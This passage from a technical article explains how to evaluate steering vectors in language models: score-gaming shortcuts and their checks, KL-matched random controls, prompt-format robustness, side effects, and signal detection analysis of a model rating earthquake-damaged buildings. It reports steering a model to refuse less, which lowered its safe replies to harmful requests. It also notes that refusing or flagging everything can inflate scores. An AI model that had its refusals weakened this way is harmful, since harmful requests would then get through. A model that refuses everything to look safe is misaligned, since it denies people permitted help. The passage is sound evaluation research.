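3. It appears in more than one format. The same vector, layer and strength should work when the answers have a different order or different labels, and in free text.
4. It leaves the output usable. Coherence, general ability and related behaviors should stay close to those of the unsteered model.

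In Raj's experiments, random vectors had almost no effect in forced choice, but the free-text hallucination grades rose whichever way the vector pointed.

### The cheapest false success for each score

Each score has an easy route to a high value, and each route has a check that exposes it.

| Score | Cheapest way to raise it falsely | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the matching letter | Favor one letter | Ask in both answer orders |
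| Share of "yes" answers | Favor "yes" | Reword the question so that "no" shows the behavior |
| Log-odds or renormalized share | Drain probability from both answers, faster from the unwanted one | Report the answer mass |
| Grader's trait score | Repeat keywords that the grader rewards | Grade each output for coherence and relevance too |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Refuse everything | Add harmless requests |
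| Rate of correcting mistaken users | Contradict every user | Add users who are right |
| Share of hazards flagged | Flag everything | Count false alarms |

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies when models decide to act, for example by using a tool. To separate a real change in that decision from a preference for "yes" or "no", it adds reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. A preference for "no" raises the measured threshold for acting with the ordinary wording and lowers it equally with the reversed wording, so it cancels when the two thresholds are averaged. Position bias cancels in the same way when a researcher averages log-odds over both answer orders. If steering changes the thresholds from 1.0 for both wordings to 0.4 for the ordinary one and 1.6 for the reversed one, the average is still 1.0, so only the model's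 preference for "yes" has changed. The ordinary question alone would have suggested that the model had become more willing to act.

Ordinary steering vectors can drain probability from the two words being compared. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) found that plain vector addition moved more probability from the pair to neutral tokens than the paper's own method did.

A model steered to refuse less can raise its score by complying with everything, so it should also be tested on harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reports this test for models steered to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. With a mean-difference vector designed to preserve proper refusals, Llama 3.2 3B went from answering 68 percent of these harmless requests to answering all of them. Its share of safe replies to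 harmful requests fell from 95 to 87 percent, so it became less safe but had not simply stopped refusing. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Safety usually fell further under adversarial prompts, so the test should include inputs unlike those used to build the vector.

### Random vectors with an equal effect on the model

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. But the later layers of a model respond strongly to some directions and barely to others, so vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. A steering vector could score higher than the random vectors just because it disturbs the model more.

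In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) match real and random vectors by how much they disturb the model's predictions. They measure this disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the distance that corresponds to the log score, here $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i / p_i')$ for unsteered next-token probabilities $p_i$ and steered ones $p_i'$. They average it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to the behavior, so it measures off-target disturbance. They set the strength of every vector so that this average falls between 0.09 and 0.11. For scale, moving a two-token choice from 50–50 to 71–29 gives a divergence of about 0.10. At small strengths, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a random vector that reaches only 0.025 needs about twice the strength to reach 0.10.

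On 128 forced-choice questions, a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector against sycophancy raised Qwen3-14B's average logit difference by 4.23. The 320 random vectors raised it by 1.12 on average, and none reached 4.23. Reversing the CAA vector lowered it by 3.90, so the average effect also depended on the direction of steering. Since a random direction is as likely as its opposite, the average rise of 1.12 means that disturbing the model is enough to raise this score. A researcher who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one could mistake such a rise for an effect of the concept.

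On seven of the 128 questions, the logit difference fell by 1.5 or more when it should have risen, and the vector did no better than the controls on a test of these worst cases. Luo and colleagues warn that they don't know how often this test would detect a real improvement. However, steering from English to French passed all their control tests in both models they tried, so the standard can be met.

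#### Controls that resemble the real vector

A stricter control keeps the training pairs but randomly swaps which answer in each pair counts as the matching one. Four of the 320 vectors built this way had a larger effect than the real vector. After correction for multiple tests, the result ($p = 0.016$) did not meet the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

This failure is hard to interpret because many of the control vectors pointed in a similar direction to the real one. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that beat it had a cosine above 0.80. If the pair differences share a common direction, random swaps mostly make the component along that direction longer, shorter or negative. Rescaling the vector to produce an equal disturbance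 then restores much of that component's strength. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with any control of this kind, since computing them takes no further runs of the model.

Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73 percent of the full effect. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the researcher has found the only direction for sycophancy. This distinction matters for claims about the model's internal structure, but not for a developer who only wants less sycophancy.

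### The same vector in other formats

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores steering by the average probability of the matching answer, then changes the prompt while keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed. The changes include relabeling A and B as 1 and 2, assigning the model a role, translating the questions into Chinese, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

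Relabeling the answers directly tests whether steering favors a particular letter. When Ding and colleagues relabeled the refusal questions for Qwen2.5-7B steered with a CAA vector, the average probability of the refusing answer fell only from 0.66 to 0.61, but the share of questions on which the model chose that answer fell from 82 to 56 percent. Many of the probabilities must have been just above one half, where a small drop changes the choice.

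The benchmark has three gates with fixed thresholds. The first requires, among other things, an average probability of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15. The second allows general ability to fall by at most 2 percentage points. The third requires the score under the worst prompt change to be at least 80 percent of the original score. Ding and colleagues report results on all three gates for refusal in four models, each steered with CAA and with inference-time intervention (ITI). None of the eight combinations passed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third.

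CAA on Gemma-7B, the only one that passed the third gate, shows a flaw in that gate. Steering raised its average probability from 0.42 to 0.58, and Base64 reduced it to 0.48. It passed because it kept 83 percent of its steered score, although 0.48 is no better than chance between two answers. CAA on Llama 2 7B ended higher, at 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77. A vector that leaves every question at 0.50, with or without Base64, would keep 100 percent of its score.

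When the questions were encoded in Base64, all the CAA and ITI averages for refusal and hallucination lay between 0.46 and 0.51. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case we can conclude little about the vectors from this result. Running the unsteered model on the same altered questions and comparing the gains would show whether the steering failed or the model could not understand the prompt.

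#### Correcting users or contradicting them

Luo and colleagues also tested their vectors on 64 science facts, each with one prompt in which the user is wrong and another in which the user is right. They scored the two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by the probabilities of complete answer choices and by the probabilities of written continuations. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right, by 0.13 to 0.29, which would also happen if steering made the models more likely to contradict users in general.

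Only Qwen's choice score improved in both situations. But when users were mistaken, Qwen's share of correct choices fell from 80 to 78 percent, so the shift in log-odds did not produce more correct answers.

Three people then rated the models' free text. When the user was mistaken, Qwen stated the correct fact on one more question out of 64 than before, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek stated it on 11 more, with no loss when the user was right. The probability scores had therefore made the wrong model look better. The sample is small, and nearly all the outputs hit the 64-token limit, so the result may not hold for full replies. An automatic grader agreed too poorly with the human ratings to replace them.

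### Side effects on other behaviors

A vector can change the intended behavior and still be unacceptable because of what else it changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models on harmful requests, hallucination or bias, then measured the effects across 17 datasets in seven areas. They summarize the side effects as the root-mean-square change over the set $D$ of datasets outside the target area:

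$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$. Squaring keeps opposite changes from canceling, so a rise of 10 points on one dataset and a fall of 10 on another give an entanglement of 10, even though they average to zero. The measure also counts improvements as side effects, and noise alone can push it above zero. A random vector with the same KL divergence would provide a baseline.

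Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on this measure. The largest changes were in social behaviors, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking, and in moral and political judgment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest average changes exceeded 10 points. Many steering papers check only general ability, a check that would have missed these changes. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama.

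Siu and colleagues normally use KL divergence on ordinary instructions to filter out vectors that disturb the model too much. When they dropped this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement more than doubled in many cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a much looser limit, rejecting an apparent success only if the divergence is 12 or more. That limit catches a collapsed output distribution but would let through most of the side effects that a strict filter is meant to prevent.

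Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. A weak vector with even weaker side effects can get a high ratio. One method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two models, despite having little effect on the bias. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this problem.

### A shifted threshold or better judgment

When a behavior has a right answer, steering can raise the score by pushing all the answers in the same direction. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to rate buildings after earthquakes as green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on frightening and on neutral photographs, which Zhou screened to exclude damaged buildings. The test covered 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others.

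Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a model might flag more unsafe buildings. It assumes that the evidence of danger follows one bell curve for unsafe buildings and another for the rest, and that the model flags a building when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint, and a positive value means that the model is reluctant to flag:

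$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe buildings the model flags, and $F$ is the share of other buildings it flags. The function $z$ converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A share of exactly 0 would make $z$ infinite, so Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The counts in this table follow from the paper's rates.

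| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Others flagged (of 28) | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear vector, negative | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Random vector of equal length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Fear vector, positive | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |

Positive steering raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged from 27 to 76 percent. The criterion fell by 1.52 and sensitivity by 0.49, so the model flagged buildings much more readily but showed no sign of being better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones. A vector for happiness had almost no effect. The random control is weak because Zhou tested only one random vector at this strength and matched it on length but not on KL divergence.

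Sixty-five buildings are too few to establish whether sensitivity fell, rose or stayed the same. The unsteered model produced no false alarms among 28 buildings, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10 percent. Its sensitivity would then be 0.66, below the steered value, and its criterion would be 0.94. The shift in the criterion would be large under either assumption about the false-alarm rate.

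The theory is an approximation for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations that should move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, but the change was distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. A shifted criterion also describes a pattern of decisions, not the mechanism that produces it. In Zhou's experiment, steering only while the model described the photographs produced 94 percent of the effect. The steered and unsteered descriptions named the same type of construction for just 27 of the 65 buildings, so the vector had changed much more than a final cutoff.

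#### What ranking accuracy and the Brier score add

Both $d'$ and $c$ use only the final decisions. If the model also gives a probability that each building is unsafe, the researcher can measure ranking accuracy, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe building gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose half of the buildings are unsafe. The model's log-odds are −1 or −3 for unsafe buildings and −3 or −5 for safe ones, each equally often. It flags a building when the log-odds are positive. The table compares adding a constant to the log-odds for every building with an improvement in judgment, which raises the log-odds by 4 for unsafe buildings and by 2 for safe ones.

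| Change in log-odds | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged | Ranking accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.875 | 0.36 |
| +2 for all | 50% | 0% | 0.875 | 0.17 |
| +4 for all | 100% | 50% | 0.875 | 0.17 |
| +6 for all | 100% | 100% | 0.875 | 0.36 |
| +4 unsafe, +2 safe | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A constant shift doesn't change ranking accuracy, so a rise in ranking accuracy is evidence that the model has become better at telling the cases apart. The Brier score, however, improves while the shift corrects excessive caution about flagging, and worsens once the shift goes too far. If the Brier score improves but ranking accuracy stays the same, steering has improved the probabilities but not the model's ability to tell the cases apart.

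Such a correction could have improved the score of Zhou's unsteered model. Its Brier score, calculated by adding the squared errors for all three ratings, was 0.93, worse than the 0.67 from giving each rating a probability of one third. Comparing Brier scores and ranking accuracy with and without steering would show more than comparing decisions alone.

Zhou compared steering with lowering the cutoff on the unsteered probabilities until the model flagged the same number of buildings, 38. Sensitivity was 0.53 with the lower cutoff and 1.03 with steering, which Zhou presents as the practical case for steering. Steering found 28 unsafe buildings and the lower cutoff found 25. A difference of three buildings is weak evidence, but the comparison is worth copying because changing a cutoff is simpler than steering and has no side effects on the rest of the output.

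### When a shifted threshold is the goal

One can object that a shifted threshold is itself a change in behavior. A model that flags 28 unsafe buildings instead of 10 acts differently, and the people inside those buildings benefit even if its judgment hasn't improved. The objection is right when the target is how readily the model does something, such as refusing, warning or asking for help. It also applies to behaviors that have no right answer, such as formality.

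When there is a right answer, the reply also depends on how bad each kind of error is. With Zhou's vector, the model found 18 more unsafe buildings but raised 10 more false alarms, so steering is worthwhile if missing an unsafe building is more than 0.56 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging all 65 buildings, which requires no model, would find another 9 but raise 18 more false alarms, so it is better than steering if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

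These numbers depend on how common unsafe buildings are, and 57 percent of the buildings in the test set were unsafe. If only 10 percent of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, the same rates would give about 49 more detections and 321 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be more than 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm for the extra detections to outweigh the extra false alarms.

The reply fails for the claim that steering made the model more accurate, more truthful or better at recognizing danger, because a constant push toward one answer can raise the score without improving any of these. It also fails when a developer measures the threshold on one task and assumes it has moved on others. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* found that, across models, the threshold, or criterion, on the paper's main test had a correlation of −0.01 with the criterion on one other benchmark and 0.51 with the criterion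 on another, though the second correlation rested on three models. A developer who wants a generally more cautious model therefore has to measure hits and false alarms on each task where caution matters.
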